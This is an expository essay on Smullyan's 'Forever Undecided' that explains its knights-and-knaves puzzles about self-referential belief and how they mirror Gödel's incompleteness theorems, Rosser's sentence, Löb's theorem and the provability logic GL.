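# Smullyan's Forever Undecided: types of reasoner and the limits on believing in oneself

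## The book, its island, and the reasoner who believes he is never wrong

*Forever Undecided* (1987), by the American logician Raymond Smullyan, is a book of logic puzzles that introduces Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what a consistent formal system of arithmetic cannot prove, and the later work on provability. Smullyan teaches these subjects through imaginary people. A logician visits an island of truth-tellers and liars, a native makes a statement about what the logician will or will not come to believe, and the reader has to work out what happens to the logician's beliefs. The answers mirror theorems about formal systems, with "he believes" in place of "the system proves". The title comes from chapter 20, where Smullyan describes a reasoner who will never believe either a certain proposition or its negation.

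Smullyan (1919–2017) studied with the logician Alonzo Church and was also a magician and a concert pianist. His first published paper, in 1957, was about languages that allow self-reference. Jabara (2018), reviewing a volume of essays in Smullyan's honour, says Smullyan wrote the paper to get at the essence of Gödel's proof by stripping away as much formal machinery as possible. Smullyan continued this project in his puzzle books, which he told the website Simply Charly he wrote so that general readers could understand deep results in mathematical logic.

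A year before the book, Smullyan covered much of the same ground for specialists in a twelve-page paper, *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986). It appeared in the proceedings of a conference on reasoning about knowledge in Monterey, California, which brought together computer scientists, economists, philosophers and linguists. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1988), a set of reviews of those proceedings, William Rapaport quotes Smullyan's description of his subject as "some curious epistemic counterparts of undecidability results in metamathematics". Rapaport declines to summarise the results, saying they would lose most of their appeal, and gives readers one of the puzzles instead.

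Reviewers liked the book but warned that it would not suit every reader. Publishers Weekly (1987) found it enjoyable for "the persevering reader". Leon Brody, in a Library Journal review that AbeBooks reprints, thought it good for serious students of logic and computing but could not recommend it to a larger audience. Bench-Capon (2017), in *Meet Me Halfway*, called the central idea clever but the book hard to read, because the mathematics is as difficult as ever, the reader must also keep track of normal, regular, peculiar, modest, conceited, reflexive and stable reasoners, and there is no index in which to look them up.

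### The island and its one useful fact

Every inhabitant of the island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. No inhabitant can claim to be a knave, because a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth.

A few symbols make the harder puzzles manageable. The letters p and q stand for any propositions, and ¬p is the denial of p. The conditional p → q ("if p, then q") is false only when p is true and q is false, and p ↔ q is true when p and q are both true or both false. A tautology is a proposition that truth tables alone show to be true, such as "p or ¬p". The symbol ⊥ stands for some fixed logical falsehood; it doesn't matter which.

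Let k be the proposition that the native speaking is a knight, and suppose he asserts q. If he is a knight, q is true, and if q is true, he is a knight, because knaves never say true things. So a visitor can conclude that k ↔ q without knowing whether k or q is true. *Forever Undecided* introduces this translation in chapter 7, and nearly everything later in the book depends on it. Suppose a married man says of himself and his wife, "We are both knaves." If k₁ means that he is a knight and k₂ that she is, the visitor gets k₁ ↔ (¬k₁ and ¬k₂), which is true only if he is a knave and she is a knight. Another native says, "If I am a knight, then there is gold on this island." If g means that there is gold, this becomes k ↔ (k → g), which is true only if k and g are both true. Smullyan points out that, by the same reasoning, no native can say "If I am a knight, then Santa Claus exists" unless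 Santa Claus exists.

When we discuss the visitor's beliefs, we need to distinguish two assumptions. The rules *hold* if k ↔ q is true whenever the native asserts q. The visitor *accepts* the rules if he believes k ↔ q whenever he hears the native assert q. He then believes that the native is honest if and only if q is true, but this does not commit him to believing q.

### What the visitor can do

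Smullyan writes Bp for the proposition that the reasoner believes p now or will believe it at some time in the future. Including the future matters because these reasoners never finish thinking and may take a very long time to reach a belief.

A reasoner is of type 1 if he believes every tautology, and believes q whenever he believes both p and p → q. He therefore believes every logical consequence of any finite set of his beliefs. Suppose he believes p and q, and r follows from them. Then p → (q → r) is a tautology, so he believes it. Since he believes p, he also believes q → r, and since he believes q, he believes r. No human being is of type 1, because there are infinitely many tautologies, and Smullyan concedes that the definition implies something like immortality.

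A reasoner of type 1 knows logic, but he need not know anything about himself. He may believe p without ever believing that he believes it.

### A remark that nobody can make

In chapter 9 of *Forever Undecided*, a native says to a visiting logician, "You will never know that I am a knight." The logician reasons that if the native were a knave, the remark would be false, so the logician would one day know that the native was a knight. But nobody can know a falsehood, so the native can't be a knave and must be a knight. The logician now knows that the native is a knight, which makes the native's remark false, so the native is a knave.

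Whether this is a paradox depends on who is listening. The native could say the same words to a corpse and be right. Smullyan therefore assumes that the listener is a reasoner of type 1 who hears the remark, accepts the rules and continues to accept them. He also replaces "know" with "correctly believe", which is easier to handle. The reasoner correctly believes p, written Cp, when p is true and he believes it (p and Bp). The native has then asserted ¬Ck, and the contradiction follows in four steps.

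1. The rules hold, so k ↔ ¬Ck is true. If k were false, Ck would be false as well, because k is part of it. Then ¬Ck would be true, and the two sides would not match. So k is true.
2. Step 1 needed only a truth table, which means that (k ↔ ¬Ck) → k is a tautology. The listener believes it. He also believes k ↔ ¬Ck, because he accepts the rules. So he believes k.
3. Since k is true and he believes it, Ck is true.
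4. Then k is true and ¬Ck is false, so k ↔ ¬Ck is false, although step 1 began from its truth.

Smullyan concludes that the scene cannot occur, and admits he was "a bit sneaky" in describing it as if it could. On an island where the rules hold, no native can say this to a type 1 listener who accepts them, just as no native can say that he is a knave. If somebody does say it, one of the assumptions is wrong, and a sensible visitor would first doubt what he had heard about the island.

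The truth table for k ↔ ¬Ck helps explain the result. The formula is true only when k is true and Bk is false, so it is equivalent to "k and ¬Bk", meaning that he is a knight and I will never believe it. A type 1 reasoner can believe this proposition, but he then also believes k, which makes ¬Bk false and his belief in the proposition wrong. In chapter 2, a theology professor gives a student an answer of this form, saying that God exists but that the student will never believe it.

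### The same remark without "correctly"

In chapter 10 the native drops one word and says, "You will never believe that I am a knight." A listener who accepts the rules now believes k ↔ ¬Bk.

The truth table now leaves two possibilities, so this scene can occur. Either the native is a knight and the listener never believes it, or the native is a knave and the listener comes to believe that the native is a knight. If the listener believes only the tautologies, the proposition k ↔ ¬Bk, and what follows from these, he never believes k, because k does not follow. The native has then spoken the truth and is a knight.

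So whether the native is truthful depends on what the listener believes. Smullyan prepares the reader for this with the old puzzle of the surprise examination. A professor promises students an exam one day this week and adds that, on the morning of the exam, they will not know it is that day. Suppose Friday arrives with no exam yet. A student who still trusts the promise will expect the exam that day, so the professor's second statement is false. If the student has begun to doubt the promise, the exam can surprise him and the second statement is true. Smullyan thinks the professor can be right only if the student doubts him.

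Call a reasoner *accurate* if he believes nothing false, and suppose that the listener is accurate. If the native were a knave, his remark would be false, so the listener would believe him to be a knight. Since the listener is accurate, the native would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. So the native is a knight. But this seems to bring back the paradox, because the listener knows as much logic as anybody. Why doesn't he follow the same argument and conclude that the native is a knight, which would make the remark false and the native a knave?

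The listener cannot follow this argument, however long he thinks, because it uses the premise that he is accurate. Smullyan stipulated only that he *is* accurate, not that he believes so. An outsider who knows that the listener is reliable can work out that the native is a knight. The listener's accuracy depends on how his beliefs relate to the world, whereas believing himself accurate would give him further beliefs to use as premises.

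### What conceit does to him

Smullyan calls a reasoner *conceited* if, for every proposition p, he believes "if I ever believe p, then p is true" (Bp → p). In chapter 10, Smullyan drops the assumption that the listener is accurate and assumes instead that he is conceited. The listener is of type 1 and believes k ↔ ¬Bk. He then reasons as follows.

1. He believes k ↔ ¬Bk, from the native's remark and the rules.
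2. He believes Bk → ¬k, which follows from the first belief. (If I believe he is a knight, then what he said is false, so he isn't one.)
3. He believes Bk → k, because he is conceited.
4. He believes ¬Bk, because by the two previous beliefs Bk would lead to both k and ¬k.
5. He believes k, which follows from ¬Bk and the first belief.

So he believes that the native is a knight, and he believes that he does not believe it. The second belief is false, because at step 5 he came to believe that the native is a knight. This holds whether or not the island's rules are true, as long as he accepts them. If they are true, his belief that the native is a knight is also false, because k ↔ ¬Bk is then true and ¬Bk is false, which makes k false. The native is then a knave, and the listener's trust in his own judgment made him one. Smullyan says that the reasoner has been "justly punished for his conceit".

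That seems a little harsh, because the proof requires so little conceit. Only step 3 uses it, and only for the conditional Bk → k. The listener could doubt every other belief he will ever hold. He only needs to think, about this one native, "if I come to believe he's a knight, he will be one", which most people would regard as ordinary confidence. Smullyan's general theorem assumes no more conceit than this. For any proposition p, a type 1 reasoner who believes p ↔ ¬Bp and Bp → p will believe both p and ¬Bp.

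For a listener who accepts k ↔ ¬Bk, trusting himself about the native alone, that is, believing Bk → k, is equivalent to believing that the native is a knight. He can replace the k after the arrow with ¬Bk, which turns Bk → k into Bk → ¬Bk. This is equivalent to ¬Bk, and therefore to k.

A conceited reasoner has a separate belief Bp → p for each proposition p. Everyday phrases like "he believes he is always right" tend to hide this detail. He need not hold the one general belief that everything he believes is true, and the symbols introduced so far could not express it, since they have no way to say "for all propositions". Refusing to claim general infallibility therefore doesn't help a reasoner who still accepts each particular case as it comes up, because the particular case is what traps him.

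The same problem can arise without an island. The theology professor might tell the student that God exists if and only if the student never believes it. The student trusts the professor, who asserts the whole "if and only if", whereas the visitor did not trust the native, who asserted only one side of it. Both listeners still end up believing a proposition of the form p ↔ ¬Bp. A native can also set the trap the other way round by saying, "You will believe that I am a knave." A conceited visitor will come to believe that the native is a knave and that he himself doesn't believe it. If the rules of the island hold, the native is a knight.

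A conceited reasoner, who trusts himself on every point, may be right about everything he believes if he never accepts a proposition of the form p ↔ ¬Bp.

Smullyan calls a reasoner *peculiar* if, for some p, he believes p and also believes that he does not believe p. Smullyan doubts that a real person could be peculiar. A peculiar reasoner is always inaccurate, because his belief ¬Bp is false, but he need not be *inconsistent*, which means believing ⊥. A type 1 reasoner is inconsistent exactly when he believes some proposition and its negation, and he then believes every proposition.

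The conceited listener shows the difference if he believes only the tautologies, k ↔ ¬Bk, all the conditionals Bp → p, and whatever follows from them. In a situation where the native is a knight and the listener has no beliefs, every Bp is false, so every conditional Bp → p is true. Both k and ¬Bk are also true, so k ↔ ¬Bk is true. Everything the listener actually believes would therefore be true in that situation, so he cannot believe ⊥. He is badly mistaken about himself, but he has not contradicted himself. To do that, he would have to notice that he believes k, and so add Bk to the ¬Bk he already believes. The definition of type 1 doesn't require him to notice this. Smullyan calls a reasoner normal if he always notices what he believes, and a normal reasoner cannot be peculiar without becoming inconsistent.

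## Self-aware reasoners and belief in one's own consistency

The conceited listener avoided contradicting himself only because he did not notice one of his own beliefs. In chapter 11 of *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan introduces reasoners who know more about their own thinking. Such a reasoner can become inconsistent even if he is not conceited. If he knows enough about himself, accepts the rules, and hears the native say "You will never believe that I am a knight", then believing that he is consistent makes him inconsistent.

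### What each type of reasoner knows

A *normal* reasoner, as we have seen, always notices what he believes. In symbols, whenever he believes p, he also believes Bp.

A reasoner is *regular* if, whenever he believes p → q, he also believes Bp → Bq. When a type 1 reasoner believes p → q, Bp → Bq is true of him, because believing p would lead him to believe q. A regular reasoner is aware of this. If a regular reasoner of type 1 believes Bq for even one proposition q, he is also normal, meaning that he believes Bp whenever he believes p. To see why, suppose he believes p. Since q → p follows from p, he believes q → p, and by regularity he believes Bq → Bp. He already believes Bq, so he believes Bp.

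| Type | Definition | What he knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believes every tautology, and believes q whenever he believes p and p → q | Logic |
| 1* | Type 1 and regular | If he believes p → q, he knows that believing p would lead him to believe q |
| 2 | Type 1, and believes (Bp and B(p → q)) → Bq for all p and q | He knows that he draws such conclusions in general |
| 3 | Type 2 and normal | He also notices each of his beliefs |
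| 4 | Type 3, and believes Bp → BBp for every p | He also knows that he notices them |

A type 2 reasoner need not be regular, because he may believe p → q without believing that he believes it. A type 3 reasoner who believes p → q also believes B(p → q), and from his general knowledge of how he reasons he infers Bp → Bq. So every type 3 reasoner is regular.

A type 3 reasoner also knows that contradictory beliefs would make him inconsistent. In symbols, he believes (Bp and B¬p) → B⊥ for every p. He starts from the tautology p → (¬p → ⊥), which he believes and knows he believes. He then twice applies what he knows about his own reasoning to get Bp → (B¬p → B⊥), which is equivalent.

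Smullyan does not define a type 5, because a type 4 reasoner already knows that he is of type 4. To know this, he must believe that he meets each condition in the definition. He believes every tautology, as well as (Bp and B(p → q)) → Bq, which covers how he draws conclusions, and Bp → BBp, which says that he is normal. Since he is normal, he also believes that he believes all of these. A type 3 reasoner may not know his own type, because he may be normal without knowing it. Because a type 4 reasoner knows his type, he can prove about himself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners with propositional logic.

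### Why he cannot believe that he is consistent

In chapter 12, a type 4 reasoner visits the island, accepts its rules, and hears a native say, "You will never believe that I am a knight." He then comes to believe each of the following.

1. k ↔ ¬Bk, from the remark and the rules.
2. k → ¬Bk, which follows from step 1 by logic (type 1).
3. Bk → B¬Bk, from step 2, because he is regular. (If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe what he said.)
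4. Bk → BBk, because he knows that he is normal. This is the only step that needs type 4.
5. (BBk and B¬Bk) → B⊥, because he knows that contradictory beliefs would make him inconsistent (type 3).
6. Bk → B⊥, from steps 3, 4 and 5.

So far the reasoner has not become inconsistent. He correctly believes that he would become inconsistent if he ever believed the native was a knight. Now suppose he also believes that he is consistent.

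7. ¬B⊥, the new assumption.
8. ¬Bk, from steps 6 and 7.
9. k, from steps 1 and 8. (He said I would never believe him to be a knight, and I never will, so he is one.)
10. Bk, from step 9, because he is normal.
11. ⊥, from steps 8 and 10.

He is now inconsistent, so his belief in his own consistency is false. The belief was not necessarily unreasonable, since he might have stayed consistent forever if he had not adopted it. Because Bp covers future beliefs as well as present ones, ¬B⊥ is a prediction about everything he will ever believe, including what he infers from ¬B⊥ itself.

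If the rules of the island really hold, the listener's consistency also determines whether the native is a knight or a knave. A consistent listener never believes that the native is a knight, so the remark is true and the native is a knight. If the listener is inconsistent, he believes everything, including that the native is a knight, so the remark is false and the native is a knave.

The listener can work out much of this for himself. Since ⊥ → k is a tautology, he can infer B⊥ → Bk by regularity, and with step 6 he has Bk ↔ B⊥. Replacing ¬Bk in step 1 with ¬B⊥ gives k ↔ ¬B⊥, so he believes that the native is a knight if and only if he himself is consistent. By regularity, believing either would mean believing the other, so he also believes B¬B⊥ → B⊥, which says that if he ever believes he is consistent, he will become inconsistent. He knows this in advance, but it does not let him conclude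 that he is consistent.

A reasoner of type 4 can believe in his own consistency, and without the native's remark the belief may do no harm. But Smullyan shows in chapter 14 that fearing the belief is enough to make it dangerous. Suppose a normal reasoner of type 1 believes, for any reason at all, that believing in his own consistency would make him inconsistent (B¬B⊥ → B⊥). If he then believes he is consistent (¬B⊥), he notices that he believes it, infers B⊥, and becomes inconsistent, as he feared.

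### Reasoners who know less

Chapter 13 of *Forever Undecided* compares four listeners, each of whom believes k ↔ ¬Bk (k is true if and only if he does not believe k). A listener who knows less about himself has to trust himself more before that trust leads him into error.

- A type 1 reasoner who believes that he is never wrong becomes peculiar, as the conceited listener did.
- A type 1* reasoner who believes that he will never be peculiar becomes peculiar.
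- A type 3 reasoner who believes that he will never be peculiar becomes inconsistent.
- A type 4 reasoner who believes that he is consistent becomes inconsistent.

The type 1* reasoner gets as far as step 3, Bk → B¬Bk, so he sees that if he ever believed k, he would also believe that he didn't believe it, which would make him peculiar. Since he thinks he will never be peculiar, he concludes ¬Bk, and therefore k. He now believes k and believes that he doesn't believe it. Smullyan finds this theorem "a bit sad", because trusting yourself not to be peculiar is far more modest than thinking yourself infallible. A type 3 reasoner follows the same argument but also notices that he believes k, which makes him inconsistent.

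A type 4 reasoner knows that being peculiar would make him inconsistent. So if he believes he is consistent, he also believes he will never be peculiar, and he ends up like the type 3 reasoner.

A type 3 reasoner can believe both k ↔ ¬Bk and ¬B⊥ and remain consistent. To see this, imagine two situations, day and night, with k true by day and false by night. Let Bp count as true in each situation exactly when p is true in the other. Then Bk is false by day and true by night, so k ↔ ¬Bk is true in both situations. So is ¬B⊥, because ⊥ is never true. Now let the reasoner believe exactly those propositions, built from k, ⊥, → and B, that are true in both situations. He believes every tautology and meets the type 2 condition. He is normal, because if p is true in both situations, so is Bp. He is consistent, because he never believes ⊥. But he does not believe Bk → BBk, because Bk is true and BBk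 is false by night. A type 4 reasoner uses this belief in step 4, and the proof fails without it.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Smullyan turns the puzzle into a theorem about mathematics by replacing "the reasoner believes p" with "p is provable in the system". Gödel used B for *beweisbar*, German for "provable". A formal system is of type 1, 2, 3 or 4 under the same definitions as before, and it is consistent if ⊥ is not provable in it. In place of the native's remark, we need a proposition p for which the system proves p ↔ ¬Bp. Gödel found a way to construct one, which a later section explains. The eleven steps then give his second incompleteness theorem in general form: if a consistent system of type 4 proves p ↔ ¬Bp for some p, it cannot prove ¬B⊥, the statement of its own consistency.

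Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with the system of *Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and he noted that the method applied to many other systems. One of these is Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) calls the conditions that take a system from type 1 to type 4 the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, which are well known to suffice for proving the theorem.

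Smullyan can stipulate that a visitor is of type 4, but a logician has to prove that arithmetic is. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, explains that proving the type 2 condition and Bp → BBp requires mathematical induction, and that many textbooks say only that the proofs are long and tedious. The puzzle thus gives the whole final argument but leaves out much of the work needed to apply it to arithmetic.

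The mathematician André Weil joked that God exists because arithmetic is consistent, and the Devil exists because we cannot prove it. Smullyan enjoys the joke but thinks it misleading, because we can prove that arithmetic is consistent, though not within arithmetic itself. He also points out that a proof of consistency from inside the system would be no reason to trust it, just as a man's claim that he always tells the truth is no reason to trust him. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

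The theorem may also help with the surprise examination paradox. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, argue that students who rule out Friday, then Thursday, and then each earlier day implicitly assume they can prove that their theory, including the teacher's announcement, is consistent. Students who only believe the theory is consistent can rule out Friday. They cannot then rule out Thursday, because they cannot prove the theory's consistency, so the exam can surprise them on any day before Friday.

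### Refusing to believe the rules

Smullyan advises any visitor who hears the native's remark to stop believing the rules of the island. The remark then gives the visitor no reason to believe k ↔ ¬Bk, and he can go on believing that he is consistent. Similarly, the theology student can stop trusting his professor. Giving up the rules seems sensible, because the visitor's only evidence for them is what he has heard about the island, and he may have better evidence that his own thinking is sound.

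In Peano arithmetic, the equivalence p ↔ ¬Bp follows from the axioms, so we could avoid it only by changing to a different system. As the next section shows, some reasoners cannot reject an equivalence of this form either, because their beliefs about themselves already commit them to one.

### The reasoner who never decides

The theorem about consistency concerns what a reasoner can believe about himself. It requires more self-knowledge than Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which concerns whether he can settle every question. In chapter 20 of *Forever Undecided*, the listener is only a normal reasoner of type 1, but he must also be *stable*, which means that whenever he believes Bp, he also believes p. Stability is the converse of normality. An unstable reasoner believes that he believes something, or will one day, when in fact he never does.

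Suppose this listener is consistent and believes k ↔ ¬Bk. If he believed k, he would believe Bk, because he is normal, but he would also infer ¬Bk from k, and so would be inconsistent. So he never believes k. If he believed ¬k, he would infer Bk. Since he is stable, he would then believe k, and would again be inconsistent. So he never believes ¬k either, and stays undecided forever about whether the native is a knight. If the rules hold, the native is a knight, because he correctly said that the listener would never believe he is one.

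A consistent, normal, stable formal system of type 1 that proves p ↔ ¬Bp can prove neither p nor ¬p. Smullyan gives a simpler version that uses the notion of truth. Suppose Paul never believes anything false, and a native of the island says, "Paul will never believe that I am a knight." As with the accurate listener in chapter 10, the native must be a knight and Paul never believes it. Since Paul has no false beliefs, he never believes that the native is a knave either. Paul doesn't need to know any logic or even visit the island. But the argument assumes that all his beliefs are true, which is much stronger than assuming they are consistent.

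Consistency alone does not guarantee stability. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is S. If S were inconsistent, Peano arithmetic would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. Every proof in Peano arithmetic is also a proof in S, and S can prove this, so S proves its own inconsistency. S is therefore unstable, because it proves B⊥ but not ⊥.

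In S, the proposition p with p ↔ ¬Bp is no longer undecidable. S proves B⊥, so it also proves Bp, because everything is provable in an inconsistent system, and from Bp it proves ¬p. Similarly, a consistent type 4 visitor who believes himself inconsistent concludes that he will believe the native is a knight, and therefore that the native is a knave. But he never believes the native is a knight, so if the rules hold, the native is a knight and the visitor is wrong about him too.

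Gödel excluded such systems by assuming ω-consistency. A system is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, of each particular number, that it does not. S proves that some number encodes a proof of ⊥ in S, and also proves of each particular number that it does not. Smullyan repeats Paul Halmos's description of an ω-inconsistent mother, who tells her child that there is something he may do, but it isn't this, and it isn't that, and so on without end. Dowek shows that an ω-consistent system containing enough arithmetic is stable, meaning that if it proves Bp, it also proves p.

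### Rosser's altered remark

The logician J. Barkley Rosser avoided the need for ω-consistency by using a different sentence. In chapter 21 the native says, "You will never believe I'm a knight before you believe I'm a knave." The listener believes p before q if on some day he believes p and has not yet believed q, even if he never believes q.

The listener is of type 1 and has a good memory. If he believes p before q, he will later believe that he did so, and that he did not believe q before p. If he is consistent and accepts the rules, he believes that the native is a knight if and only if he never believes k before ¬k.

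If a consistent listener ever believes k, he never believes ¬k, so he believes k before ¬k and remembers this. He then believes the native's remark is false, so he infers ¬k and becomes inconsistent. If he instead believes ¬k, he never believes k, and he remembers that he did not believe k before ¬k. He then believes the remark is true, so he infers k and again becomes inconsistent. A consistent listener therefore never believes either k or ¬k, whether or not he is stable. The corresponding sentence is undecidable even in S, even though Gödel's sentence is decidable there.

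Rosser's idea also affects the second theorem. Call p *Rosser-provable* if the system has a proof of p with no earlier proof of ¬p. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes that if the system is consistent, the Rosser-provable propositions are exactly the provable ones. Yet Peano arithmetic, assuming it is consistent, can prove that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable. It has a proof of ¬⊥, and it can check that none of the finitely many earlier proofs is a proof of ⊥. A later proof of ⊥ would not make ⊥ Rosser-provable, because the proof of ¬⊥ would precede it.

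This does not contradict Gödel, because Rosser-provability cannot meet all the type 4 conditions. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and also Toshiyasu Arai, found a version that meets the type 2 condition. If B means this version of provability, arithmetic is like the reasoner of day and night, who is of type 3 and safely believes that he is consistent. Arai found another version for which arithmetic proves Bp → BBp, but that version does not meet the type 2 condition.

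## Löb's theorem, modest reasoners and type G

The type 4 visitor became inconsistent by believing that he was consistent. In chapter 15 of *Forever Undecided*, another type 4 reasoner starts with a belief about himself that sounds harmless. He has rheumatism and is considering the mineral baths on the island of knights and knaves. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, and that if he believes it will work, it will. The reasoner trusts his doctor and takes the cure, but the next day he starts to worry because he has no evidence that it works or that he will ever believe it does. A native says to him, "If you ever believe I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

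He will come to believe that the cure will work, even though he has no reason to think that the native is a knight.

### How he comes to believe in the cure

Let c be the proposition that the cure will work. The reasoner comes to believe each of the following.

1. Bc → c, from the doctor.
2. k ↔ (Bk → c), from the native's remark and the rules.
3. Bk → B(Bk → c), from step 2, because he is regular. (If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe what he said.)
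4. Bk → BBk, because he knows that he is normal.
5. Bk → Bc, from steps 3 and 4, because he knows how he draws conclusions (type 2).
6. Bk → c, from steps 5 and 1.
7. k, from steps 2 and 6. (Step 6 is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.)
8. Bk, from step 7, because he is normal.
9. c, from steps 6 and 8.

These are all beliefs, and some of them may be false. We know that he ends up believing in the cure, so Bc is true. If the doctor was right, Bc → c is also true, and the cure works. If the doctor invented the story to cheer him up, the cure may fail, but he will still believe in it. He will also believe in it if the island's rules are false, as long as he accepts them. If the rules do hold, the native is a knight exactly when the cure works.

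The proof never uses the doctor's reason for saying Bc → c. Suppose the reasoner thinks "if I ever believe this bridge is safe, it will be safe" only because he trusts his own judgment. A native then says, "If you ever believe I'm a knight, the bridge is safe." By the same nine steps, the reasoner concludes that the bridge is safe, although his belief has no effect on whether it is.

Chapter 16 has a version without a doctor. A diamond may be hidden on the island, and a native tells a type 4 reasoner two things: "If you ever believe I'm a knight, you'll believe the diamond is here," and "If you ever believe I'm a knight, the diamond is here." From the second statement the reasoner works out, as in steps 3 to 5, that if he ever believes the native is a knight, he will believe the diamond is there. This is what the native told him first, so he concludes that the native is a knight and that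 the diamond is on the island. This time, if the rules hold, he must be right. He does believe the diamond is there, so the first statement is true and the native is a knight. The second statement is then also true, and since the reasoner believes the native is a knight, the diamond is there.

### Löb's theorem and Henkin's question

The native in the cure puzzle is needed only for step 2. Smullyan calls a reasoner *reflexive* if for every q there is some p such that he believes p ↔ (Bp → q). One way to become reflexive is to visit Löb's Island, where for every proposition q some native tells the visitor, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then q is true." A reasoner of type 4 who is already reflexive and hears the doctor's opinion will believe in the cure without having to meet a native.

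By M. H. Löb's theorem, a reflexive reasoner of type 4 who believes Bq → q also believes q. Likewise, a reflexive system of type 4 that proves Bq → q also proves q. In *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, Salehi (2017) sets out the standard proof of the second incompleteness theorem line by line and points out that replacing ⊥ with any other sentence turns it into a proof of Löb's theorem.

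Peano arithmetic is a reflexive system of type 4. People who trust it accept, for every sentence q, that if q is provable in Peano arithmetic, then q is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this conditional only when it also proves q. If it is consistent, it therefore cannot prove even "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". Since Peano arithmetic disproves 2 + 2 = 5, a proof of this conditional would give a proof that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable, but by Löb's theorem it would also give a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, making Peano arithmetic inconsistent.

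Löb answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence h is provable if the system proves h ↔ Bh, which makes h equivalent to its own *provability*. The island version is a native who says, "You will believe that I am a knight." The answer seems as if it could go either way. If the listener comes to believe it, the native has told the truth, and if he never does, the native has lied.

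A type 4 listener who is not reflexive may or may not come to believe that the native is a knight. But a reflexive one believes k ↔ Bk, so he believes Bk → k, and by Löb's theorem he believes k. The native's prediction is therefore correct, and if the rules hold, the native is a knight. Henkin's sentence is provable in the same way. If a native instead says "You will never believe that I am a knave", the reflexive listener believes ¬k ↔ B¬k, so he comes to believe that the native is a knave, which makes the remark false.

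### Modest reasoners

Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if he believes Bp → p only when he believes p. A conceited reasoner believes Bp → p for every p, so a reasoner who is both modest and conceited believes everything. A modest reasoner of type 1 still believes Bp → p for every p he already believes, so modesty does not mean having a low opinion of oneself.

In these terms, Löb's theorem is the statement that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. The limit on believing in one's own consistency follows directly from modesty. The proposition ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, so a modest reasoner of type 1 who believes that he is consistent also believes ⊥. Because he is modest, he reaches this conclusion without a native or any knowledge of his own reasoning.

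A reasoner *believes he is modest* if he believes B(Bp → p) → Bp for every p. A reasoner of *type G* is a type 4 reasoner who believes he is modest. Smullyan shows in chapters 18 and 19 that four descriptions fit exactly the same reasoners:

- a type 4 reasoner who is modest;
- a type 4 reasoner who believes he is modest (type G);
- a type 3 reasoner who believes he is modest;
- a type 4 reasoner who is reflexive.

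To prove that a type G reasoner really is modest, suppose he believes Bp → p. Since he is normal, he believes B(Bp → p), and since he believes he is modest, he infers Bp. From Bp and Bp → p he infers p.

To prove the converse, let m be the proposition that the reasoner is modest about p, B(Bp → p) → Bp. A type 4 reasoner can carry out the argument of the last paragraph about himself, so he believes Bm → m. If he is modest, then he is modest about m, so he believes m.

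The third description is more surprising, because a type 3 reasoner may be normal without knowing it. Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently discovered that if he believes he is modest, he must also believe he is normal. Smullyan's proof uses Cp (p and Bp), as in the puzzle about correct belief. The reasoner comes to believe each of these:

1. BCp → Bp, because Cp → p is a tautology and he is regular.
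2. p → (BCp → Cp), from step 1.
3. Bp → B(BCp → Cp), from step 2, because he is regular.
4. B(BCp → Cp) → BCp, because he believes he is modest about Cp.
5. BCp → BBp, because Cp → Bp is a tautology and he is regular.
6. Bp → BBp, from steps 3, 4 and 5.

### The native he carries with him

It remains to show that a type G reasoner is reflexive, which explains why Smullyan's advice to stop believing the rules of the island cannot help him. For any q, he believes Bq → B(Bq → q), because q → (Bq → q) is a tautology and he is regular. He also believes B(Bq → q) → Bq, because he believes he is modest. So he believes Bq ↔ B(Bq → q). Let p be the proposition Bq → q. Replacing Bq in p with the equivalent B(Bq → q), which is Bp, shows that he believes p ↔ (Bp → q), so he is reflexive.

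If q is ⊥, then p is ¬B⊥, and the equivalence becomes ¬B⊥ ↔ ¬B¬B⊥. The reasoner therefore believes "I am consistent if and only if I will never believe that I am consistent." This has the same form as k ↔ ¬Bk, with his own consistency in place of the native's honesty. To avoid this belief, he would have to give up part of his logic or part of what he believes about his own thinking.

He also cannot rule out any future belief. Suppose he believes ¬Bp for some p. Since ⊥ → p is a tautology, he believes B⊥ → Bp, so he infers ¬B⊥ from ¬Bp. But a modest reasoner who believes ¬B⊥ is inconsistent. A consistent reasoner of type G may never believe that the moon is made of cheese, but he cannot believe that he never will. Similarly, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that any given sentence is unprovable in Peano arithmetic.

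If he is stable as well as consistent, he cannot believe that he is inconsistent either, because a stable reasoner who believes B⊥ also believes ⊥. He therefore never decides whether he is consistent. He also cannot know that he is stable, because if he believed BB⊥ → B⊥, he would believe B⊥ by modesty and then ⊥ by stability.

### Three modal logics

The laws these reasoners follow had a separate history in modal logic, the study of what is necessarily or possibly true. Between 1910 and 1920 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis published a series of axiom systems for necessity. If we read B as "it is necessary that", the definitions of types 3, 4 and G become three such systems.

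The system K has as axioms all tautologies and every formula B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq). Its two rules are to infer q from p and p → q, and to infer Bp from a proof of p. The second rule corresponds to being normal. It does not make p → Bp a theorem, just as a normal reasoner need not believe that he believes everything true. K4 adds Bp → BBp. GL, which Smullyan calls G, adds B(Bp → p) → Bp. A reasoner of type 3, 4 or G believes every theorem of K, K4 or GL respectively, whatever propositions we substitute for the letters.

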